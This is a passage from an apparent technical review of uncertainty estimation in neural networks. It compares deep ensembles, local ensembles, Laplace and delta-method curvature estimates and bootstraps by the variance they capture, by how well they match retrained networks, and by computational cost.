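As training continues, the seed variance disappears and the resampling variance rises to the value given by the inverse curvature. That value does not depend on t, so the undamped formula describes how a fully trained model depends on its labels but contains no information about its seeds.

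Exactly flat directions behave in the opposite way. If the second feature is always 0 in the training data, training never moves θ₂ from its starting value, whatever the labels are. The seed variance at (1, 1) then stays at 1 after long training, while the resampling variance is 0.125, all from θ₁. A network with more parameters than training constraints has many such directions.

### Local ensembles as a sharp cutoff

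The weight e^(−2ht) is close to 1 when h is much smaller than 1/(2t), and close to 0 when h is much larger. Local ensembles round these weights to 1 for flat directions and 0 for steep ones, and use the scale ε in place of s². The rounding is exact when the flat directions have zero curvature and training time is unlimited. A local ensemble therefore estimates the part of seed variance that comes from random starts.

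This also gives a meaning to the two settings that Madras and colleagues left open. The scale ε is the variance of the initial weights, and m is roughly the number of eigenvalues above 1/(2t). A network trained for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 has t = 1,000, so the cutoff is a curvature of about 0.0005, measured on the loss that the optimizer minimizes. In the two-parameter example at t = 25, the cutoff is 0.02, so θ₂ counts as steep and its weight of 0.135 is rounded down to 0. Choosing m = 1 would round it up to 1.

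The rule is only a rough guide for real networks. It ignores momentum, changes in the learning rate, and the different variances that initial weights usually have in different layers. It also assumes that the curvature stays constant from the random start to the solution. The linearization theorem in the previous section justifies this assumption for very wide networks, but the gradients of ordinary networks usually change a lot during training.

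### Why damping mixes the two variances

Damped inverse curvature contains both kinds of variance. Suppose that each network starts from its own random parameters θ₀ with variance s², trains on labels with fresh noise, and pays a penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from its start. Along a direction of curvature h, the final parameters then have variance

λ²s²/(h + λ)² + σ²h/(h + λ)².

The s² term comes from the random starts and the σ² term from the labels. If s² equals the prior variance σ²/λ, the sum simplifies to the damped Laplace variance, σ²/(h + λ). He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace this way of drawing posterior samples to earlier work on "randomised priors", where it is exact for models linear in their parameters.

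With λ = 1, the Laplace variance at (1, 1) in the two-parameter example was 0.58, with 0.48 from the random starts and 0.10 from label noise. The label-noise part is the same as the Ho estimator of Nodet and George. The following table describes only the spread around one solution.

| Method | Seed variance | Resampling variance |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Yes | No |
| Local ensemble | The part from random starts | No |
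| Inverse curvature, undamped | No | Yes, if the noise assumptions hold |
| Inverse curvature, damped | Yes, if λ matches the random starts | Yes, if the noise assumptions hold |
| Sandwich formula and RUE | No | Yes |

In practice people rarely choose λ to match the initial weights, so the seed part of a damped estimate usually has an arbitrary size.

### Ensemble variance and Bayesian variance in wide networks

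In very wide networks, researchers can compute the variance across random starts and compare it with the Bayesian variance. He et al. did this for regression with squared error. The result depends on two quantities for each pair of inputs: the covariance of the network's outputs before training, and the inner product of the two prediction gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel.

A network's output before training is a sum of hidden activations multiplied by random last-layer weights. If those weights have variance 1, the output's variance is the squared length of the last-layer part of the gradient. A Bayesian model that gives every parameter a prior variance of 1 starts with a variance equal to the squared length of the whole gradient. A deep ensemble starts with less variance because its initial variance leaves out the earlier layers' part of the gradient.

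For example, suppose that the gradients at a training input a and a test input b each have squared length 2 and inner product 1, and that the initial outputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. Training without noise changes the prediction at b by half as much as the prediction at a, since 1/2 is the ratio of the inner product to the squared length. The random part of the trained prediction at b is then f₀(b) − 0.5 f₀(a), which has variance 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. The Bayesian variance computed from the gradients is 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5, and a Bayesian model of the last layer alone gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

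He et al. prove that, in the wide limit, the ensemble variance is always at least the last-layer Bayesian variance and at most that of the full Bayesian model. With noisy labels, the same order holds for networks trained with randomised priors. So a standard deep ensemble does not sample from a Bayesian posterior, even with infinitely wide networks and infinitely many members.

They also added the missing variance by giving each ensemble member an extra random function that training cannot change. This function is built from the network's initial gradient and a new random draw of the parameters before the last layer. On a one-dimensional regression problem, the modified ensemble matched the Bayesian variance, while standard ensembles were overconfident away from the data. The modification also reduced confident errors when digit classifiers were shown images of letters, but it brought no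 clear improvement when CIFAR-10 classifiers were shown photographs of house numbers.

Plenk and colleagues extend the comparison to classifiers. There the ensemble's distribution has no closed form, so they approximate the gradient of the loss by a linear function around the average solution. If the initial outputs have the tangent kernel as their covariance, the Laplace covariance minus the ensemble covariance is

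βΘAᵀ⁻¹H\*A⁻¹Θ, with A = ΘH\* + βI.

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from initialization, H\* is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and Θ is the tangent kernel. Θ is evaluated between test and training inputs at the two ends of the expression, and among the training inputs inside A. As the previous section reported, this difference is never negative. Standard networks have a smaller initial covariance, which lowers the ensemble variance further, so the Laplace variance is still larger.

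For squared error, the Laplace variance exceeds the variance across starts by exactly the label-noise variance σ²h/(h + λ)² from the split above. In the single-example case from the previous section, the Laplace variance was 0.0099 and the variance across starts was 0.0001. The gap of 0.0098 is what new labels with a noise variance of 0.01 would add. A larger Laplace variance is therefore not necessarily an error, because it includes uncertainty about the labels that a deep ensemble cannot measure.

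For classifiers, the Laplace covariance that Plenk and colleagues use is that of the logits multiplied by √β. The covariance of the network's own logits is larger by a factor of 1/β. The Laplace variance therefore still exceeds the ensemble variance for any β up to 1, and at β = 0.01 it does so by far more than the formula gives.

### Measuring the two parts in real networks

Jain and Bates measured both parts by training many classifiers. They used mutual information instead of variance. Mutual information is the entropy of the average predicted probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it is zero when all the networks agree. For a two-class problem with a large dataset, they show that it is approximately the variance of the predicted probability p divided by 2p(1 − p), so the same variance gives higher mutual information when the prediction is confident.

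Mutual information splits in the same way as variance. For a dataset D and predicted probabilities p,

seed part = E_D[ H(E_seed p) − E_seed H(p) ],

resampling part = H(E_D E_seed p) − E_D[ H(E_seed p) ],

where H is now the entropy. Jain and Bates first trained a deep ensemble on the full dataset. They then reweighted the training examples at random with Dirichlet weights, as in the Bayesian bootstrap, and trained a whole ensemble on each reweighted dataset. With 25 reweighted datasets and 25 seeds, this takes 650 networks per task, including the original ensemble. For ImageNet, they used ten of each.

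They tested four tasks:

- ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.
- ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet, with the 1.28 million images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.
- A small network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant from the features of a pretrained ResNet-50, with 900 training images (ISIC).
- TinyBERT, a pretrained language model with 14.5 million parameters, fine-tuned to sort 120,000 news articles into four topics (AG News).

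For each task, they plotted the two parts for every test example and fitted a line through the origin. The slope gives the typical size of the resampling part relative to the seed part. The table also gives the ratio of the original deep ensemble's variance to the seed part. Dividing this ratio by one plus the slope gives the ensemble's approximate share of the total.

| Task | Resampling relative to seed | Deep ensemble relative to seed | Deep ensemble as a share of the total | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
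|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% | 0.94 |
| AG News | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% | 0.97 |
| ISIC | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% | 0.95 |

The variance due to random seeds was the larger part in every task, and the deep ensemble's variance was close to it in both size and ranking. An ordinary ensemble therefore measures about half of the total variance on ISIC and nearly 90% on CIFAR-10.

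The true resampling parts may be even smaller, because an average over 25 seeds still contains some seed noise, which makes the averages for different datasets differ more. If the arithmetic is the same as for variance, this noise adds about 1/25 = 0.04 to each ratio, or 1/10 = 0.10 for ImageNet, which has ten seeds.

Other choices in the experiment had the opposite effect. Ordinary bootstrap samples, which leave out some examples entirely, raised the ratio on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.24 and on AG News from 0.37 to 0.47, though it fell slightly on ISIC. Each weight has a variance of about 1 in both cases, so to first order the two kinds of weights should give the same resampling variance, and an influence function cannot explain the difference on CIFAR-10. That difference probably arises because a network can still memorize an example with a low weight but not one that is missing. Training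 on only 5% or 25% of the CIFAR-10 images also raised the ratio, to about 0.2.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 epochs and reached an average accuracy of 83%, well below what this architecture achieves with longer training. On a quadratic loss, seed variance shrinks and resampling variance grows as training continues, so longer training might have given a higher ratio, but Jain and Bates did not vary the training time.

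They conclude that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than more data. This makes sense for the averaged prediction, since averaging K networks divides its seed variance by K. But averaging doesn't reduce the resampling variance, so that becomes the main source of variance in a large ensemble's prediction. Disagreement between members doesn't measure it.

### The influence-function estimate

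These results may help explain why the bootstrap that Jain and Bates simulated on MNIST gave a mutual information about a tenth of the dropout estimate. The simulation leaves out seed variance, and if the part of the variance due to resampling is as small on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, we would expect an estimate ten times too small.

The comparison is too indirect to confirm this. Besides the weaknesses described in the section on resampling, the dropout estimate came from a different network, trained with dropout in its last layers. Confirmation would require comparing the simulated networks with the resampling part of the variance, measured by retraining on the same task. The four main experiments included that retraining, but the MNIST experiment did not.

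A second experiment used datamodels instead of the curvature. Datamodels are linear functions, fitted to the results of many real training runs, that predict a network's output from the weights on its training examples. On CIFAR-10 they also gave a lower variance estimate than dropout, and the two estimates had a high rank correlation. This fits the explanation that data reweighting leaves out the variance due to the seed, but the datamodels reduced each ten-class problem to two classes, and Jain and Bates suggest that this could also have lowered the estimate.

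### Separate solutions

On a quadratic loss with no exactly flat directions, seed variance fades with training. In real networks it is usually the larger part of the ensemble's variance, for at least two reasons. Flat directions preserve some of the random initialization, as above, and the loss has many separate minima, so different seeds can reach different ones.

A one-parameter model shows what curvature misses in the second case. Let f(x, θ) = θ²x₁ + θx₂, with one training example x = (1, 0) and label 1. Both θ = 1 and θ = −1 fit the example exactly, and gradient descent reaches one or the other depending on the sign of the starting value. At the test input (0, 1) the two solutions predict 1 and −1, so an ensemble with random starts has a variance of 1. The curvature of the loss at either solution is 4. With a noise variance of 0.01, the inverse-curvature estimate at (0, 1) is therefore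 0.01/4 = 0.0025. A local ensemble finds no flat direction, so the parameter looks well determined from either solution.

Separate solutions can make the same predictions. In the product network θ₁θ₂x, the parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do so even though they lie on different branches of the hyperbola θ₁θ₂ = 1. Distance between parameters is therefore a poor guide to disagreement. Fort and colleagues also found in 2019 that networks around one solution make similar predictions, though these networks can lie relatively far from it in parameter space. They attributed the success of deep ensembles to random starts that lead to solutions with different predictions.

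*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) states that ensemble members reliably end up in different basins, meaning different low regions of the loss. It also cites a 2020 finding that, after a certain point early in training, runs that continue with different data orders reach solutions connected by a straight line of low loss. Randomness late in training therefore tends to produce variation within one basin.

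Madras and colleagues accept that their method cannot fully replace an ensemble, which can find several solutions. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg attribute diversity between solutions only to methods that train several full networks, and rate it as the strongest source of uncertainty estimates. Rabanser (2025) similarly argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that networks saved at different points of one training run mainly capture the variance within a basin. Yet in Rabanser's tests on image classifiers, disagreement among these checkpoints identified likely errors about as well as a deep ensemble, and combining the two worked best. Missing the other basins may affect the size of the estimated variance more than the ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

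### Adding local spread to each ensemble member

If an ensemble covers the separate solutions and a curvature method covers the region around each one, combining them should give a more complete estimate of the predictive variance. For K solutions with predictions μₖ and local variances vₖ, the combined variance is the average of the vₖ plus the variance of the μₖ. In the one-parameter model, that is 0.0025 + 1.

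Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether adding local spread around each member improves an ensemble's predictions. They trained 30 networks for each of five settings. Three settings used image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, one used a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences, and one used a network that predicts the energy of molecules. They then built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks, with and without the local spread.

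The local spread came from three post-hoc methods. The first was the last-layer Laplace approximation, and the second used a normalizing flow to refine the Laplace Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. The third, SWAG, continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the parameters along the way, so its spread reflects the random order of the data. SWA uses only the average of those parameters and has no spread. The table gives each method's average rank across the settings by the likelihood of held-out data, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

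| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA, no spread | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Local spread helped a single network, but its advantage shrank as the ensemble grew. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble beat almost every version with local spread. Some of those versions did marginally better, but only on the molecules.

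Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Taking more than 200 samples from the combined distribution made no difference, and weighting the members by their performance on validation data gave almost equal weights. They also multiplied the covariance around each member by a factor between 0.001 and 1, for Laplace and SWAG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In nearly every case, a factor below 1 gave better predictions than the unscaled covariance. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate factor beat both the plain ensemble and the unscaled covariance, although the gain was smaller in larger ensembles.

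Jordahn and colleagues probably got this result because of how they chose the size of the local spread. They tuned the prior variance or the learning rate separately for each network, to give the best likelihood on validation data. A single network is usually overconfident, so this tuning can make the local spread large enough to cover all the missing uncertainty, including the disagreement with other solutions. An ensemble then counts that disagreement twice. They suggest that tuning the members jointly might help, and also mention the crude Gaussian shape and the restriction to the last layer.

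The test is limited evidence about curvature, because none of the methods used the curvature of the whole network, and the score measures the quality of the averaged predictions, which may not improve when the variance becomes more accurate. The versions with local spread remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even in large ensembles, but their predictions on familiar data were worse.

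### What ensembles also miss

The spread of an ensemble is an incomplete standard for a curvature estimate because it can miss variation between datasets. Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks on an artificial regression problem, using ten seeds on each of 20 generated datasets. An ordinary deep ensemble of ten networks matched the variance between seeds but fell below the total variance across seeds and datasets. The other methods they tried, including ensembles trained on bootstrap samples, also gave systematically low estimates. A bootstrap sample contains only examples from the original dataset, so it reproduces the variation between datasets imperfectly. With little data, some Bayesian methods gave higher values, but Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the function rather than a better estimate.

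Even the full grid of 200 networks cannot reveal a systematic error that they all share. The regression problem had a region where the true function changed quickly and the labels had almost no noise. Regularization made the networks miss the function there in the same way, so their predictions barely differed. The ensemble's noise estimate also included part of its error. If the true noise variance at an input is 0.1 and the prediction is always off by 0.3, a network that learns the noise level from its errors will estimate a variance near 0.1 + 0.3² = 0.19.

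The quadratic model has the same problem. Suppose that the best fit for θ₂ were 2 instead of 0, and that training from random starts around zero stopped at t = 25. The average θ₂ would be 1.26, so the average prediction at (1, 1) would be 0.74 below that of the best fit, while the standard deviation across seeds would be only 0.37. Adding seeds would estimate the average prediction more precisely but would not reduce the 0.74 error.

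Curvature estimates share this weakness, because they describe variation around the trained solution or around the fit that the data and the penalty favor. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any such estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty and using held-out data or expert knowledge to check separately for systematic error. The lower bound applies to the methods they tested with retrained networks, but an inverse-curvature estimate with a large prior variance can also be too high, as the wide-network comparison and the near-zero curvature of confident classifiers suggest.

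## Measured against networks that were actually retrained

Researchers propose curvature estimates as a replacement for retraining, so the most direct test is to retrain the network several times and compare the variances. A good estimate would rank inputs by variance in the same order as the retrained networks do, and its variances would match theirs in size. Few experiments check either property directly. Most measure how well each method detects errors or unfamiliar inputs, which an estimate can do well without matching the ensemble's variance at any input.

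### Ranking inputs

Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks on each of four tabular datasets, varying only the random seed. For every test input, they compared the standard deviation of the twenty predictions with the local ensemble score. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes. They attribute the weaker diabetes result to noisier data, since the standard deviations there were about ten times as large as on the other datasets.

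These correlations probably overstate how well the method works, because the score for each input was an average over all twenty networks. Someone who has trained only one network gets a single, noisier score. If the scores from two separately trained networks have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula for averages of noisy measurements implies that a correlation of 0.87 for the average of twenty scores falls to about 0.63 for one score.

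Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning*, judged the delta method against networks retrained on resampled data. They trained 100 bootstrap copies of each of the two small classifiers from the section on inverse curvature, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. The delta method's estimate came from one network trained on the original data. Each of the 10,000 test images has ten class probabilities, so each dataset gave 100,000 pairs of standard deviations. The squared correlation was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. When they repeated the delta method on 16 networks with different initial weights, the agreement varied more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 estimate depends partly on which network the user trained.

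The experiment was a favorable case for the delta method. The networks had a strong weight penalty, and their accuracy was nearly the same on the training and test images, about 98% on MNIST and about 70% on CIFAR-10. They had not memorized their training data, so the residuals and the curvature had not shrunk toward zero the way they do in many modern classifiers.

Some of the correlation may also come from the class probabilities. Both methods usually give a small standard deviation to a class with probability close to 0 or 1, whatever the curvature. A comparison with p(1 − p), which can be computed without the curvature, would show how much this matters, but Nilsen and colleagues did not include one.

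### Getting the size right

The delta method's standard deviations agreed less well with the bootstrap's in absolute size. They were too large on MNIST and too small on CIFAR-10. The fitted lines passed through the origin, so multiplying each dataset's estimates by its own constant would correct them. The constant is below one for MNIST and above one for CIFAR-10, so applying either to the other dataset would make the estimates worse.

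Using too few eigenvectors affected the size of the variance estimates more than their ranking. With the smallest number that Nilsen and colleagues tried, the squared correlation was 0.90 on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, and adding more raised it by only 0.04 and 0.08. The size of the estimates kept changing until they used about 600 eigenvectors for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which is less than 1% of the directions in either network.

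How the delta estimate compares with the spread of retrained networks also depends on what varies between those networks. In one version of the bootstrap, all 100 networks started from the same initial weights, and in the other each had its own. The spread was larger with separate initial weights because it included some seed variance as well as resampling variance, so the same delta estimate looks smaller against that version.

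Gibson and colleagues tested the size of their bands differently, on the noisy sine curve from the section on resampling. The bands should contain the true curve at 90% of the test points. The table also gives the results that involve retraining, the coverage outside the range of the training inputs, and the time each method took after the first network was trained.

| Method | Coverage inside the training range | Coverage outside it | Time (seconds) |
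|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 18% | 37% | 2.1 |
| Retrained bootstrap | 74% | 61% | 4.1 |
| Laplace approximation | 75% | 75% | 0.01 |
| Simulated bootstrap with tuned scale | 90% | 86% | 0.03 |
| Sampling from the full posterior | 82% | 96% | 19.1 |

The deep ensemble did far worse than either curvature method. The network has only 31 parameters, so the data determine it fairly well, and training from different seeds gives nearly the same curve. That curve still differs from the true one because of noise in the labels, which all the members share. Gibson and colleagues warn that this result does not show a general failure of ensembles, and the members usually differ more when the networks are larger. The result does show that matching an ensemble's variance can be the wrong goal when resampling variance dominates.

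The retrained bootstrap's coverage was also too low, possibly because its networks shared a systematic error. The simulated version probably did better only because its scale was tuned.

In Nodet and George's one-dimensional regression, the jackknife estimate stayed close to the spread of 100 retrained networks even with uneven noise, which is still the closest match in absolute size. None of these experiments includes a comparable check for a network with millions of parameters.

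### Likelihood and error detection

A good predictive distribution requires more than the variance across models. Schulam and Saria turned each method's variance into a Gaussian distribution by adding a constant noise variance, estimated from the training residuals. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of the test outcomes, where lower is better. The "one gradient step" column shows the version of RUE without curvature.

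| Dataset | Deep ensemble | RUE | One gradient step | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.39 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 4.12 |
| Concrete | 3.05 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 4.09 |
| Energy | 1.40 | 2.27 | 2.32 | 3.66 |
| Yacht | 1.18 | 3.02 | 2.99 | 3.88 |
| Robot arm | −1.19 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Naval propulsion | −4.17 | −3.33 | −3.01 | −2.74 |
| Power plant | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 4.51 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.47 |

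The ensemble was best on every dataset. On the yacht data, the geometric mean of the probability density it gave the true outcomes was about six times RUE's. But Schulam and Saria copied the ensemble figures from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose networks had different training settings and predicted a separate noise level for each input. Schulam and Saria also trained on only about 600 examples for the four datasets at the bottom of the table. For the first four, they trained on 90% of the data, and the gap is still large on two of these.

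The curvature is probably not the main reason for the ensemble's lead over RUE. RUE and the version without curvature differ by 0.05 or less on seven of the eight datasets, while the ensemble leads RUE by more than 0.05 on all eight. More accurate predictions and the separate noise levels are likelier explanations. Schulam and Saria used the same training settings for every dataset and suspect that tuning them would have improved RUE's results.

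Gibson and colleagues compared the methods more fairly on California house values, using the same 641-parameter architecture for each. They scored the predictive distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole distribution with the outcome. Their simulated bootstrap had the best score, and its 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the outcomes. The deep ensemble had similar coverage but a somewhat worse score, even though averaging several networks usually makes predictions more accurate. The Laplace approximation had the worst score because its intervals were much too wide. The two curvature methods started from the same trained network, so the choice and scale of the covariance mattered more here than retraining. However, the simulated bootstrap had an advantage because the researchers tuned its scale for 90% coverage on validation data.

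Finding a classifier's mistakes only requires ranking its predictions by uncertainty. Nodet and George compared their estimators, Ho and HeC3, with an ensemble of ten retrained networks on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for Ho and 0.86 for HeC3. For a vision transformer, the ensemble reached 0.80 and both estimators reached 0.75. These gaps are small but unlikely to be chance, because the results hardly varied over five runs.

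The last-layer versions were further behind, as reported in the section on large networks. The comparison leaves out the classifier's highest class probability, which takes no extra computation and often detects mistakes well. The comparison therefore shows that the estimators come close to an ensemble, but not that either is worth computing to detect mistakes.

### Unfamiliar inputs

In an early comparison in 2021, Sharma and colleagues tested their sketch of the Fisher matrix against an ensemble of five retrained networks on three regression and three classification tasks. The sketch often detected unfamiliar inputs as well as the ensemble or better. These inputs included white wines for a network trained on red ones, and pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing taken at times of day and in weather that differed from the training data. A Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors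 also matched the ensemble in many of the tasks, but it took longer at test time and was very sensitive to the damping.

Newer results are less favorable. Quint tested the same sketch in 2026 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a standard set of unfamiliar images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AUROC for detecting images from similar and very different datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Similar datasets | Very different datasets |
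|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher sketch | 95.7% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 95.8% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Five retrained networks | 96.6% | 91.1% | 94.6% |

The ensemble scored about two points higher than the sketch on both kinds of images and was also more accurate. At the threshold that detects 95% of the unfamiliar images from similar datasets, the false-positive rate was 39.4% for the sketch and 40.4% for the ensemble, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

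Outside image tasks, the ensemble does not always perform better. In Quint's 11 tasks with simulated robots, the networks learned from expert controllers to predict a mean and a noise variance, and the unfamiliar data came from random actions. Among the six methods tested, the five-network ensemble had a better mean rank than the Laplace approximation at detecting the unfamiliar motion (2.6 against 4.2), but the two were almost equal on the likelihood of that motion (3.0 and 3.1). The table shows three of the tasks.

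| Robot | Loss under shift, ensemble | Loss under shift, Laplace | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 14.4 | 6.4 | 0.579 | 0.401 |
| HalfCheetah | 9.7 | 5.6 | 0.969 | 0.945 |
| Hopper | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.903 | 0.641 |

Measured by average negative log-likelihood, the ensemble did much worse than Laplace on the ant and the half-cheetah. Results varied a lot over the ten seeds, and each difference is only about twice its standard error. The direction makes sense, though, because the likelihood penalizes a variance that is too small much more than one that is too large, and five networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. The ensemble's variance could therefore be higher for unfamiliar motions and still be far too small. Quint's Laplace approximation had a tunable prior variance, which can widen its distribution where the data provide little information.

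The two methods were closer when Quint checked whether uncertainty rose with error size on the unfamiliar motion, with mean ranks of 2.3 for the ensemble and 2.9 for Laplace. A user who cares about large errors would therefore lose less by using Laplace than the detection scores suggest.

The Fisher sketch failed on most of the robot tasks that Quint reports in detail. In a separate comparison with three seeds, its average AUROC over the 11 tasks was 0.51, about chance. Its AUROC was 0.995 for a robot arm that pushes objects, but 0.11 for the ant and 0.03 for the hopper, so the sketch rated nearly all of the hopper's unfamiliar motion as more certain than its familiar motion. This is possibly because the Fisher matrix divides the squared gradient of the predicted mean by the predicted noise variance, which lowers the score of an unfamiliar input if the network predicts a lot of noise for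 it. A plain prediction gradient would not have this problem because it isn't divided by the noise variance.

### Running time

Curvature methods save training runs, so their advantage depends on how long training takes and how many networks the alternative needs. Nilsen and colleagues timed the delta method and a bootstrap on the same graphics card. For each method they used the smallest number of eigenvectors or networks that gave stable results, which was 50 networks for the bootstrap.

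| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training 50 bootstrap networks | 4 h 8 min | 7 h 37 min |
| Computing the eigenvectors | 43 min | 61 min |
| Bootstrap time per image | 0.3 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Delta method time per image | 9.8 ms | 17.7 ms |

Including the time to score every training and test image, the delta method was 4.6 times as fast on MNIST and 5.9 times as fast on CIFAR-10, according to Nilsen and colleagues. (The times in their own table give 5.8 for CIFAR-10.)

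This advantage would disappear against an ensemble of five networks, the usual default. Dividing the bootstrap times by 50 gives about 5 minutes of training per MNIST network and 9 minutes per CIFAR-10 network. Five networks would take about 25 minutes on MNIST and 46 minutes on CIFAR-10, which is less time than computing the eigenvectors takes. The true times might be somewhat longer, because training 50 networks in parallel may use the graphics card more efficiently than training five.

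If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation estimated from five networks has a sampling error of about 35%, compared with 10% for 50. The curvature estimate has no sampling error of this kind, although it can be wrong for other reasons. The comparison with 50 networks is the relevant one when a precise variance is needed at each input, but five may be enough for a rough warning signal or a more accurate average prediction.

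Curvature estimates save more computation when networks take longer to train. Nodet and George report that their estimators took minutes to compute, while an ensemble of vision transformers on CIFAR-10 took hours to train. Their method makes a few passes over the data instead of hundreds of exact matrix-vector products. Training 50 of Quint's robot networks took only about 20 minutes, so training five would take about two minutes, and a curvature estimate would save little computation.

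Even for a large model, estimating variance from curvature can take longer than retraining. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two approaches for SmolVLA, a robot-control model with 550 million parameters. The full Laplace approximation required too much computation, so the researchers applied it only to the last layer and kept only the diagonal of the Hessian. This still took about five hours for each trained model on one graphics card, longer than training a second network.

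Training a second network also gave better results. The researchers computed an uncertainty score from a pair of models and checked whether the robot succeeded less often when the score was higher. The relation was much stronger when both models were trained networks than when the second was a random draw from the Laplace distribution. They tested a very reduced form of the Laplace approximation, so a covariance over more of the network might do better. But people make the same reductions when a model is large, and training a second copy took less computation here, probably because the training started from a model that already worked.

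### Cost per prediction

A curvature method leaves more of its computation for test time than an ensemble, which does most of its computation during training. In the timings of Nilsen and colleagues, the delta method took about 30 times as long per image as 50 networks on MNIST, and more than 20 times as long on CIFAR-10. It computes a gradient for each of the ten classes and multiplies each gradient with every stored eigenvector. For MNIST, with 600 eigenvectors of 93,322 entries each, this comes to about 560 million multiplications per image. The eigenvectors also take up as much memory as 600 networks.

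The delta method's slower predictions therefore eventually use up the time it saves in training. Based on the times in the table, it stops being faster overall than the 50 networks after about 1.3 million images on MNIST and 1.4 million on CIFAR-10. A research project may never classify that many images, but a service that classifies ten per second would do so in less than two days.

The same calculation works for other networks. Let T be the time to train one network, S the time to compute the curvature, c the time for a forward pass, and q the extra time that the curvature estimate takes per input. The two approaches take equally long after

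n = [(K − 1)T − S] / [q − (K − 1)c]

predictions. If q is smaller than (K − 1)c, the denominator is negative, and a curvature method that starts out ahead stays ahead however many predictions the user makes.

Which case applies depends mostly on the number of outputs. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so for a network with one output and a diagonal covariance, q is a little over 2c, compared with the 4c that a five-network ensemble adds. With ten classes and a gradient for each, q is about 20c.

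Quint's CIFAR-10 network took 8,010 seconds to train, and running 50 copies took 7.26 milliseconds per image, or about 0.15 milliseconds each. At those speeds, a curvature method that computes ten gradients per image would save time over an ensemble of five networks for roughly the first 14 million images. This estimate leaves out S and the matrix multiplications, which would both lower it. With 1,000 classes and the same times, the limit would be about 110,000 images.

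Computing the gradient for only one output, such as the logit of the predicted class, raises the limit. But it loses the covariances between classes, which the variance of a class probability depends on. Keeping only the last layer is faster than an ensemble for any number of predictions, but it was worse at finding mistakes in Nodet and George's tests.

Sampling whole networks from a Laplace approximation avoids computing gradients at prediction time but requires a forward pass through each sampled network. Quint's Laplace approximation for the robots used 100 draws, so each prediction needed 20 times as many passes as the five-network ensemble. Sharma and colleagues also found that sampling made the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation slower than their sketch, which needs no draws. Sampling saves only training time, and a user who makes many predictions would be better off using that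 time to train more networks.
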